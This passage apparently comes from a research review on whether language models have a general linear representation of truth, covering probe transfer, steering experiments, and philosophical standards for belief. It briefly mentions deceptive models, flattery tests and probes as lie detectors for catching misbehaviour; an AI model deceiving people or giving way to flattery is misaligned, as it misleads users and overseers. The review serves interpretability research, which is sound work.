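Sampling noise lowers cosines too, so a comparison between tasks needs a baseline from within one task. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) gets one from 100 pairs of positive and negative messages in each language, spread over 25 topics. It splits the topics at random into two halves, computes a sentiment direction from each half, and averages the cosine between the two directions over 100 splits. Keeping each topic in one half prevents shared topics from inflating the result. If two halves of the same task only reach 0.5, a cosine of 0.5 between two tasks is no evidence that their directions differ. Noël's prompt experiment had such a baseline,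 so noise can't explain the low cosines between his wordings.

Two probes with a high ordinary cosine can also disagree. The probes (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the data has variance 1 along the first coordinate and 10,000 along the second, their weighted cosine is −0.98.

### Comparing predictions and effects

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares probes from different layers by the cosine between their weights and how well each predicts a model's preferences from another layer's activations. The two measures mostly agreed. Probes from layers 29 to 59 had cosines of at least 0.5 with one another, and from layer 26 onwards a probe trained at one layer predicted well at the others. The ordinary cosine can therefore be informative, but here probes with cosines not far above Azizian and colleagues' cutoff transferred well.

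Two scores can be uncorrelated without being independent. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) gives the example of activations spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. The scores along two perpendicular directions are then uncorrelated, but an activation with the highest possible score on one must score zero on the other.

Other measures compare how directions affect the model's output. In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed weighting the cosine by the covariance of the vectors that the model uses to turn its last activation into token probabilities. This measure needs one matrix per model, whereas the Mahalanobis version needs one per test set.

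In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of similarity between features in sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Two features can have similar directions, be active on the same texts, or change the output in the same way when removed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active in proportion to each other.

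If the later layers act as a fixed linear map, the similarity of effect is the similarity of activity times the cosine between the two directions after the map. Two features with perpendicular directions (cosine 0) can have identical effects, because the map can send both directions to the same output change. The later layers of a real model are not linear, so this holds only approximately, and only for small changes to the activations.

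## Does a direction that classifies across contexts also change behaviour across contexts?

A direction that classifies accurately across contexts sometimes changes behaviour across them too, but not always. Adding a truth direction to a model's activations can make the model label false statements as true, and a truth direction from one set of questions has slightly improved answers on three other sets. But some directions that classify well steer no better than random ones. In the one experiment that compared a general truth direction with domain-specific ones, the general direction made answers slightly worse.

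### Reading a feature and using it

A probe along w reads an activation x by computing w·x. Steering replaces x with x + v and lets the later layers continue from there. If v is small, an output m, such as the log probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", changes by about

g·v

where g is the gradient of m, which gives the rate at which m rises with each number in the activation. How well a direction classifies depends on how text affects the activation. How well it steers depends on g, and so on what the later layers do with the activation. If they ignore a feature, pushing along it changes nothing, even if a probe can read the feature perfectly. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such a representation epiphenomenal, meaning that it is present but has no effect on the output.

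Suppose a model stores truth in two numbers. Each averages +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with noise of standard deviation 1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The later layers use only the first. The table compares three directions. Each push along a direction is just large enough to raise the score on that direction from its average for false statements to its average for true ones.

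| Direction | Accuracy as a probe | Push | Share of the gap closed in the number the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), difference of means | 97.5% | (2, 2) | 100% |
| (1, 25), linear discriminant analysis | Over 99.9% | (0.08, 2.08) | 4% |
| (0, 1), second number only | Over 99.9% | (0, 2) | 0% |

The two better probes hardly affect the output, because they rely on the cleaner copy of the information, which the later layers ignore.

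A direction can also be a sum of features, v = a + b, where a raises m and b lowers it. Both may help a probe classify, but their effects on m partly cancel. The gradient g varies from prompt to prompt, so adding v may raise m in one context but lower it or leave it unchanged in another.

### Marks and Tegmark's interventions

Marks and Tegmark ran an early test of this kind on LLaMA-2. Their prompt contained two labelled Spanish translations, one false and one true, then a third translation followed by "This statement is:". They added a vector θ to the activations at the third translation's last word and full stop when it was false, and subtracted θ when it was true.

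They measured the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" and turned the change into a normalised indirect effect. For false statements this is

(average after the push − average before) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

If the difference in probability averages +0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the push raises the average for false statements to +0.1, the effect is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5. An effect of 0 means the push did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. The formula for true statements swaps the two classes.

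None of the probes were trained on Spanish translations. The last training set is the text without factual claims from the section on negation, which ends in either a probable or an improbable token.

| Training data | Estimator | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
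| | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
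| | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

According to Marks and Tegmark, the three kinds of truth probe classify the Spanish translations about equally well. But in the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction changes the model's answers much more than the logistic regression direction does. In the 70B model, nearly every truth direction can make the model label true statements "FALSE", and the estimators differ mainly in how well they make it label false statements "TRUE".

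Some of the gap may come from the length of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each θ so that, according to its own probe, it turns the average false statement into the average true one. For a probe with weights w and a difference of means δ, this gives

θ = w (w·δ)/|w|²

The length of θ is therefore |δ| times the cosine between w and δ. The cosine is 1 for the difference of means and smaller for any other direction, so logistic regression always gives a shorter push. If its cosine is 0.2 to 0.3, as is typical of the task-success probes in the section on estimators, its pushes were less than a third as long as those from the difference of means.

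Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, removed this difference by giving every push the same length, |δ|. In LLaMA-2-13B, they pushed the activations of a premise, such as "December is during the winter for New York", towards "false". They then used a probe along the same direction to read a hypothesis, such as the claim that New York's shortest days are in December. The probe's probability that the hypothesis was true fell by up to about ten percentage points when the premise supported it, and rose when the premise contradicted it. If later tokens had only copied the push, the probability would have moved the same way in both cases, so the model seems to use the premise's position along the direction when it processes the hypothesis. Pushes along the logistic regression direction still had less effect than pushes along the difference of means.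 These results are probe readings and don't show whether the model's written output changes.

Marks and Tegmark also found that accuracy can rise while the effect falls. Adding "smaller than" sentences to the "larger than" ones makes the probes more accurate on the Spanish translations, but in the 13B model it reduces the effect of the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26, which they call surprising. Length could again be the reason. In the 13B model, the classes separate in opposite directions for the two kinds of sentence, so pooling the sentences cancels much of the gap between the class means and leaves a shorter δ. This does not happen in the 70B model, where pooling hardly changes the effect. Repeating the experiment with a longer push along the pooled direction would test this explanation.

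The direction from probable and improbable text is a bigger problem for the claim that these interventions change a representation of truth. It is a direction for text probability, but its difference-of-means version still has an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark report effects only on Spanish translations, where the true statements also tend to be the probable ones. Negated translations would be a better test because truth and probability are opposed in them. A direction for association or probability could push the label the wrong way, whereas a truth direction should not.

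### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested whether a truth direction makes a model's answers more truthful. They trained a probe on the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B, using right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. The best single head separated them with 83.3% accuracy. They then chose the 48 best heads and, at every token the model generated, added to each head's output

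α σ θ

where θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α sets the strength.

The table compares directions, each at the strength that worked best for it. The first column is the truthfulness score multiplied by an informativeness score, so a model cannot do well by answering "I have no comment" to everything. The last column is the model's accuracy when it chooses among fixed answers.

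| Direction | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| Random | 31.2% | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| CCS | 33.4% | 34.7% | 26.2% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% | 45.1% | 28.8% |

The difference of means clearly outperforms the other directions even though Li and colleagues tuned the strength for each one, so the length of the push cannot fully explain its advantage in this experiment. The random direction has almost no effect. The method's drawback is that a stronger push makes the model decline to answer more often.

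Li and colleagues used the same heads, directions and strength on other datasets without retuning. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. They describe the gains on the first two as not large, but they measured these gains by multiple choice, and using the difference of means raised multiple-choice accuracy by only 3.1 points on TruthfulQA itself. On this comparison, most of the effect carried over. They did not report results for random directions on the new datasets, so some of the gain could come from disturbing the model in ways unrelated to truth.

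### General against domain-specific directions

Ying and colleagues compared the effects of general and domain-specific truth directions in Llama-8B. They obtained both with Stratified INLP, which extracts directions that work on all domains first and then extracts what is left in each domain. They added one direction at a time to the output of layer 15 and tested the model on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. Each question came with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The measure was the change in

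log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The domain-specific directions raised this gap by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be enough for monitoring, but that reliable steering seems to need domain-specific ones.

The effects are tiny. A rise of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by 1.05, and a fall of 0.07 multiplies it by 0.93. The push did almost nothing when the model initially preferred the wrong answer, which is where it would matter most. Among the tenth of questions where the model was already most confident in the correct answer, domain-specific directions added about 0.10 and the general one subtracted about 0.11. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the interventions change the model's confidence but do not reliably flip its answers.

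The paper also reports results at only one strength, α = −2. For small pushes the effect is roughly proportional to α, so a push of +2 along the general direction would probably widen the gap by about 0.07. Whether the direction helps or harms therefore depends on which end counts as "true", and testing a range of positive and negative strengths would make this clear. The effects are small enough that a random push might match them, but the paper describes no test with random directions.

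It is also unclear how many directions Ying and colleagues used. They mention 14 domain-specific directions and one general one, then say that they ran the experiment with 10 general and 5 domain-specific ones. The second pair of numbers may refer to rounds of INLP. If the first pair is correct, the experiment compares an average over 14 directions with a single direction, and a single direction could easily have an unusual effect by chance.

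The test set may also favour the domain-specific directions, because SimpleQA consists of factual questions and many of the domains consist of factual statements. The general direction's training data include flattery, which Ying and colleagues give as the likely reason that direction failed. The direction specific to flattery lowered the gap even more than the general one did. Training a general direction without flattery would test this explanation, as would using a test set about flattery.

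If the general direction is a sum of domain-specific ones, as Ying and colleagues suggest, steering with it may fail because only the parts influence the output. The domain-specific directions in this experiment cannot be those parts, because INLP makes them perpendicular to the general ones, so no sum of them could point along a general direction. If the suggestion is right, the parts must be directions that Ying and colleagues did not steer with.

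The experiment also gives tentative evidence of the opposite mismatch. Directions from statements about general facts or chemical elements improved the model's answers to questions outside their own domains, although they were near chance as probes on most other domains. If random directions had no such effect, these directions would classify in one context but steer in others.

### Steering vectors under new prompts

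Research on steering for other behaviours covers many more contexts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition, the method that averages differences between multiple-choice answers, to 40 datasets, most of which concern personality traits or behaviours relevant to AI risk. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they recorded the logit (the model's score for a token before conversion to a probability) of the answer that shows the behaviour, minus the logit of the other answer. They added the steering vector with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the logit difference against the multiplier. The slope, which they call steerability, is an estimate of g·v.

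The slope varied widely between questions in every dataset. In several datasets it was negative for almost half the questions, so on those questions the vector reduced the behaviour it was supposed to increase. A moderate positive average can hide this by combining strong effects on some questions with reversed effects on others.

One cause was the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the desired answer was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No". Steering still worked better when the desired answer was in one position than in the other, and the better position differed between datasets. Balancing removes the letter from v, but the later layers can still respond to v differently when the desired answer is "A", and that difference is a property of g.

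To test new prompts, Tan and colleagues added instructions to the system or user message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The rank correlation between steerability under the original and new prompts was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Datasets that steered well under the original prompts therefore mostly still did, but the average effect was smaller, particularly in Qwen, and a rank correlation does not measure that drop. Tan and colleagues conclude that the vectors generalise reasonably well but not perfectly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites them for a more negative claim, that generalisation to unfamiliar prompts or minor rephrasing is often poor.

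Transfer tended to be somewhat worse the more the unsteered model's behaviour differed between the two prompts, with correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

Across datasets, behaviours that are easier to classify seem to be easier to steer, but this is only a tendency. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had a positive effect on average, but many individual examples moved the wrong way, and the vectors often pointed in different directions. Steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative training examples pointed the same way, and when the two classes were further apart. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language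 Models* (2026) also finds that simple measures of separation correlate with steerability across model families, after controlling for major confounders.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts individual steering failures into types. In the most common type, the prompt's activation lies on the negative side of the steering direction. This type accounts for 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the model family. The paper attributes it to missing knowledge, meaning that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt. Another 10% to 27% of failures occur where the output is highly sensitive to small changes in the activation. There, the linear approximation g·v is probably inaccurate even for small steering steps.

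### Directions that classify but do not steer

Several studies from 2026 found accurate probes whose directions have little effect on behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measures the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the one that best controls it. The angle is close to 0° for output format but about 83° (cosine 0.12) for hallucination, defined as making up answers about things that do not exist instead of declining. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along the directions of hallucination probes corrected 0% of errors in models of several sizes and architectures.

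Results can also differ between concepts in the same experiment. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that several probe directions for a model's internal states shift its behaviour as predicted, but a direction for the audience's expertise can be read from the model without steering it. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports a similar failure for empathy and rules out a weak intervention as the explanation. Adding or removing empathy directions at every layer only partially changed automated empathy scores, although the same kind of manipulation had worked with a sentiment direction in earlier research.

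*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies whether errors in a model's written reasoning carry through to its answer, has the most thorough controls. A logistic regression probe could predict how examples would behave. But across 11,556 generations with different strengths, layers and datasets, pushing along the probe's direction was no better at changing behaviour than pushing along four random directions. In one group, none of 726 examples changed. In another group, pushing along eight directions at once changed 14 of 57 examples (25%), compared with at most 5% for any single direction, so the behaviour may depend on several directions together.

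The models may still use the information despite these failures. The last experiment used logistic regression weights, which can mislead. In Marks and Tegmark's table, the weights had an effect of 0.13 in LLaMA-2-13B, while the difference of means had an effect of 0.77 on the same sentences about cities. A researcher who tried only the weights might have concluded that the model barely uses its representation of truth. Researchers should therefore at least try the difference of means too before reporting that a readable concept has no effect on behaviour.

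### How to test for causal generality

A direction is causally general if pushing a model's activations along it changes the model's behaviour as intended in contexts that weren't used to find the direction. An experiment could establish this for truth as follows.

1. Estimate the direction from some contexts, and use only those contexts to choose the layer, the tokens and the strength.
2. Test it on several contexts left out, including some where the likely confounds reverse, such as negated statements and requests for false answers.
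3. Push in both directions and at several strengths. A real effect should grow with the strength, at least for small pushes, and should change sign with the push.
4. Repeat the test with many random directions of the same length, and give directions from different estimators the same length too.
5. Report the effect in each context, along with the share of examples that move the wrong way. Divide each effect by the effect of a direction estimated in that context, as Tan and colleagues do, to show how much is lost in transfer.
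6. Measure the damage to unrelated abilities, since a push that makes the model incoherent can also change its answers.

Random directions are an easy control to beat. With 4,096 dimensions, the effect of a random push has a standard deviation of only about 1.6% of the largest possible effect for that length. Almost any push along the few directions in which activations mostly vary might also change the output. A stricter control is the difference of means computed from the same training activations with shuffled labels, rescaled to the same length. This direction is unrelated to truth but lies where the activations vary. A direction for text probability is a useful third control, because it came close to the truth directions in some of Marks and Tegmark's tests.

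Removing the direction tests whether the model needs it. Adding a direction shows that it can change the output, but the model may normally rely on something else. If erasing the direction leaves the model's judgements of true and false intact, the model does not need it, even if adding it has a strong effect. LEACE is a suitable tool for erasing the direction.

Li and colleagues' transfer experiment would need the fewest additions. Running the random and shuffled-label directions on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU would show whether the gains of 1.5 to 4.7 points come from truth. Their method should also be easy to try on questions where the user asks for a false answer. Pushing the model along the direction should make it disobey more often if the direction represents factual truth, and obey more reliably if it represents the answer the user wants.

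## Does failed generalisation mean that a model has no single representation of truth?

A model may still have a single representation of truth when a probe fails to generalise. The failure shows that the direction the probe learned in one context doesn't work in another, but a different direction may work in both. Successful transfer is also limited evidence for a single representation, because a probe can transfer by tracking something that correlates with truth, such as what most people believe. The answer also depends on what counts as a representation of truth, and philosophers have proposed standards for this.

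### What researchers conclude from the evidence

Marks and Tegmark think a general truth direction emerges as models grow. They think small models rely on surface features, and larger ones develop more abstract features on top of these. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, one of the pair suggests the same development may happen from layer to layer within a single model. Bürger and colleagues also think a general direction exists, and attribute the failures on negations to a second, polarity-sensitive direction. Liu and colleagues, who trained on 41 datasets, argue for a "universal truthfulness hyperplane", a flat boundary that separates true from false on every task.

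Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several "geometries of truth" that depend on the task and can't be reconciled. Orgad and colleagues similarly argue that models encode truthfulness in a different way for each skill.

Ying and colleagues think both sides can be right, because general directions, task-specific directions and directions shared by a few domains can all exist in the same model. Bao and colleagues think the answer depends on the model, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Poulis and colleagues argue that claims of universality hold only within limits set by the layer, the type and difficulty of the task, and the instructions in the prompt. They don't propose how many directions there are.

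Azizian et al. and Orgad et al. studied answers that the model wrote, while Bürger et al. mainly studied statements that it read. A model could represent the truth of statements it reads along one direction and still have no common signal for its own mistakes in trivia and algebra.

The view of Ying and colleagues is the easiest to defend, partly because almost any pattern of successful and failed transfer fits some mixture of general and specific directions. The view would be more informative if it predicted, before any transfer test, which domains share a direction.

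### From failed transfer to separate representations

A failed transfer test rules out only the direction tested, so the model may still have a general truth direction elsewhere in its activation space. Ying and colleagues make this point against earlier work, arguing that transfer can fail because researchers haven't found the general direction. They also note that good transfer doesn't rule out highly specific directions alongside the general one.

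However, it is almost too easy for a direction to work in every context that a researcher has tested. Let δₖ be the difference of means in context k. A direction w scores true statements above false ones on average in that context if w·δₖ > 0. For two contexts A and B, we can try

w = δ_A/|δ_A| + δ_B/|δ_B|

If θ is the angle between the two differences, then w·δ_A = |δ_A|(1 + cos θ), and the same holds for B. Both products are positive unless the differences point in exactly opposite directions. For n contexts, requiring w·δₖ = 1 in each one gives n equations in thousands of unknowns, which have a solution whenever none of the differences is a linear combination of the others.

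Even if the model has ten unrelated truth features, there is therefore a direction that ranks true above false on average in all ten domains. Its accuracy depends on the noise, as in the perpendicular-axes example in the section on varied data. It is more useful to ask whether the direction works in contexts that were not used to choose it, and whether the model uses it, than whether it exists.

Failed transfer also has at least five explanations that are compatible with a shared representation. Earlier sections describe the experiments behind them.

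| Explanation | What goes wrong | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor estimator | The weights cancel nuisance features of the training context | With the same balanced training data, logistic regression was 79% accurate on role-played lies and the difference of means 90.5% (Bürger and colleagues) |
| Confounded training data | The probe learns a mixture of truth and a correlate | Probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, but balanced data give a direction that works on both (Bürger and colleagues) |
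| Truth value not computed | There is nothing at that token for a probe to find | With a prompt asking whether the equation is correct, a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on others like them (Poulis and colleagues) |
| Label with a different meaning | "True" means factually right in one dataset and obedient in another | A probe trained on requests for dishonesty scored 0.28 on plain facts (Ying and colleagues) |
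| Wrong layer | The model hasn't yet separated truth from polarity | In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on city facts had an AUROC of about 0 on negations, but they worked in the middle layers (Poulis and colleagues) |

The failure on flattery is harder to explain in these ways, unless the model sincerely deferred to the expert.

Changing the layer and the token didn't fix the failed transfer from trivia to word problems either, but that test was about the model's own mistakes, not statements it read.

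These alternatives limit how much a single failure should change anyone's mind. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that two tasks share a truth component and that they don't. If they share one, the five problems might still spoil half of all transfers, and if they don't, 95% might fail. After one failure, the probability of a shared component is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.34

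The first failure lowered the probability that the model has a single representation of truth from 50% to 34%. More failures with the same estimator at the same layer lower it by less, because the same problem may have caused them all. Failures that persist after a researcher has changed the estimator, the layer and the training data should count for much more.

A single representation of truth also doesn't have to be linear. But Azizian and colleagues' small neural networks did no better than a linear probe on new tasks, which is some evidence against a simple non-linear representation.

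### From successful transfer to truth

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why correlates of truth are hard to exclude. To train and test a probe, researchers need statements whose truth is settled and unambiguous. For these statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to check online, being true and believed by most Westerners, or being accepted by scientists. A probe that tracks one of these properties would score the same as a truth probe on every such dataset, so adding more of them wouldn't reveal the difference.

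The calculation for failed transfer also applies to successful transfer. If tasks without a shared truth component transferred only 5% of the time, one success would raise the probability of a shared component from 50% to 91%. If a common correlate let 30% of them transfer, one success would raise that probability only to 62.5%.

Bao and colleagues argue that if a simple classifier can separate true from false statements, the model must already represent them differently. Their classifiers were close to chance on a model with random weights, which supports this. But the results would be the same if the trained model represented only what people commonly say.

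Statements that are true but widely disbelieved would help separate truth from common belief. TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions come close. The correctness direction that Armstrong and colleagues computed from science questions helped much less on TruthfulQA than TruthfulQA's own direction. This could be because the science direction partly tracked accepted opinion, or because the two sets of questions differ in format. A good test would use only questions that the model answers correctly and most people get wrong, because if the model has learned the misconception, a probe that tracks what the model represents as true should agree with common belief.

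### Why training might produce a truth encoding

Language models learn to predict text, and text contains many falsehoods, so it isn't obvious why a model would represent truth at all. According to Ying and colleagues, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that a linear encoding of truth can emerge under simplified assumptions. The paper leaves open whether the encoding generalises across several relations, such as where a city is and when a person was born.

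Tracking truth could help a model to predict text. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all documents come from reliable writers, who make true statements 95% of the time, and half from unreliable writers, who do so 50% of the time. If the first statement in a document is true, the next one has a 0.79 probability of being true. If the first is false, that probability is only 0.54. A model that tracks whether the first statement is true can therefore predict the second one better.

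In this example, the mark is useful even if the second statement is about another topic, which favours a shared encoding. But the mark only has to encode whether the writer is reliable. If reliable writers share a mistaken belief, a statement of that belief should get the same mark as a true one. So training might in this way produce an encoding that generalises widely but does not represent truth.

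### What would count as a belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann reject some sceptics' argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. They say this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, not for true beliefs, yet we track the truth in some domains because it helps. An online summary of their paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, adds that we should expect systems to track truth in many contexts as a means to other goals, but that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter".

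The usual ways of measuring belief don't work well on models. One way is to pay people for their forecasts. Someone who announces probability x is paid 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − x² if it turns out false. If they actually give the claim probability p, their expected payment changes with x at the rate 2(p − x), so it is highest when x = p. But a language model can't receive the money, and it's unclear whether it would care about money if it could. However, researchers can read and edit all of a model's activations, which they can't do with a person.

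Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the model, in the form of a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and whose tags the model uses when it works out what to write. They propose four standards for such a representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to different degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

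### Accuracy

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should have true beliefs about. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity. Someone interpreting a stranger's language starts by assuming that the stranger is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but makes no such assumption about monetary policy.

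Truth directions do well by this standard, because many probes separate simple true and false statements almost perfectly. The standard covers only questions that we expect the model to get right, and it is unclear whether the hard equations are among them. The low scores on counting and multi-step equations therefore don't clearly count against truth directions.

### Coherence and the effect of a premise

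Coherence means that beliefs fit together, so a statement and its negation should get opposite readings, and paraphrases should get the same one. The representation should also cover combinations of statements. For example, a coherent probe that gives two statements a probability of 0.9 each must give their conjunction a probability between 0.8 and 0.9.

Researchers can check such relations without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. This also means that coherence can't identify truth by itself, because everything that is true in a consistent novel obeys the same rules.

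Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction meets the requirement for negation at the layer they chose. It does less well on conjunctions and disjunctions, with about 75% accuracy. AUROC can't show whether a probe respects the bounds on a conjunction's probability, so a proper test would need calibrated probabilities.

A coherent believer should also change their mind when they learn something relevant. Schouten and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences in Llama-2 7B and 13B, and in OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. In one pair, the premise is that four children are playing in some water, and the hypothesis is that the children are wet. They measured the premise effect, which is the probability the probe assigns to the hypothesis after the premise minus the probability it assigns without it.

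Unrelated premises, or premises made of random characters, should have no effect. The expected effect of a premise that the prompt calls incorrect depends on what the model relies on. If it relies on the prompt, the premise shouldn't support the hypothesis. If it relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, the prompt's denial should make no difference. Schouten and colleagues measure each error as a multiple of the premise effect.

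Suppose the probability that the children are wet is 0.50 without a premise and 0.80 after the premise. The premise effect is then 0.30.

| Text before the hypothesis | Probability | Expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated premise | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.09/0.30 = 0.3 |
| The premise, called incorrect, if the model trusts the prompt | 0.62 | 0.50 or less | 0.12/0.30 = 0.4 |
| The premise, called incorrect, if the model trusts its own view | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.18/0.30 = 0.6 |

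The last two errors add up to 1 for any probability between 0.50 and 0.80, so no model can satisfy both expectations. Comparing the two errors shows which policy the model is closer to following.

Schouten and colleagues found that the probes generally respond to premises, but often also to contexts that shouldn't matter. The kinds of error depended on the layer, model and data. Their intervention on premises, described in the previous section, suggests that the model uses the direction when it draws inferences.

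So a truth probe's reading should change when the context contains evidence. A probe that didn't respond to the water would be a poor guide to what the model represents about the children. But changes caused by irrelevant text do count against coherence.

The flattery test is a borderline case, because a professor's opinion is some evidence about the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs should also be stable over a conversation, but they mention the idea that new information shouldn't generally dislodge some of them. A model that gives up a well-supported answer because of one short biography would not have a stable belief in this sense.

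### Uniformity and use

Uniformity, the standard closest to the question of failed transfer, requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that one decoding method works for all of them. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that reverses between subjects as two methods, even if it lies along the same line. The early layers therefore fail this standard for affirmative and negated statements. Later layers do better, since the direction that Poulis and colleagues learned there from one-operation equations also worked on simple facts, negations and conjunctions.

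Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, meant to let researchers read beliefs in areas where they have no labels. A probe trained on all ten of Ying and colleagues' domains doesn't yet show that they can, because each domain contributed labels. Herrmann and Levinstein would also accept a method that reads different layers for different sentences, if researchers could predict the right layer from a sentence's structure. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable in later layers for equations than for facts, which suggests that such a rule might exist, but nobody has yet developed one that works on new tasks.

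A model that fails uniformity may still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein write that a model might track truth in a piecemeal way, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them.

Use means that the representation affects the model's output as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and seeing whether the model stops recommending an umbrella in the rain. This is difficult to interpret because we don't know what else affects the output. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one write different things, though both do better with true beliefs.

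Ying and colleagues' general direction steered slightly worse than their domain-specific ones, which is weak evidence against the model using the most general directions. The general direction is still a truth direction by their definition, which depends only on what a probe can read. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, it would be a poor candidate for a belief unless further tests showed that the model uses it.

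Marks and Tegmark's direction from city statements and their negations comes closest to meeting all four standards. It is accurate, handles negation, transfers to some other subjects and changes the model's labels for Spanish translations. But a direction for probable text also changes those labels.

### Can any probe define truth for every sentence?

Logic sets a limit on what any truth probe can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* lists the theorem on the indefinability of truth among the results for which logicians know him. Roughly, the theorem shows that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, applies the idea to probes with this sentence:

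"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

A probe will misclassify a sentence which claims that the probe's output for that sentence is FALSE. If the output is TRUE, the sentence is false, and if the output is FALSE, the sentence is true. The same argument applies to any probe that people can describe in English, linear or not.

Jansma also tried paradoxical sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B. He trained it on 120 sentences, and it was 94% accurate on 36 others. Its scores on the paradoxical sentences varied without any clear pattern. Self-reference alone didn't cause this, since the probe correctly scored "This sentence is written in English."

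Allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1 solves only part of the problem. If "This sentence is not true" has truth score x, it should also have the score 1 − x, and x = 0.5 satisfies both. But no score is consistent for "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5." If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is completely true and should score 1. If its score is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and should score 0.

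Jansma's argument is compatible with a probe being right about every sentence that isn't about the probe, and he says that truth probes could still help people understand models and catch misbehaviour early. He is arguing against the idea of a probe as an oracle, including the hope that improving models will converge on one representation of the world as it really is.

The possibility of paradoxical sentences also has no bearing on whether a model has one truth direction or many, because someone could write such a sentence even about a system of a hundred task-specific probes and a rule for choosing between them. The failure of probes to transfer between statements about cities and statements about equations needs a different explanation.

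The argument also doesn't rule out a perfect probe for belief. Suppose the probe always correctly reports what the model believes. If the model believes Jansma's sentence, the probe outputs TRUE, so the sentence is false and the model is mistaken. If the model disbelieves it, the probe outputs FALSE, so the sentence is true and the model is mistaken again. In both cases the probe has reported the model's belief correctly, even though the model can't be right about the sentence.
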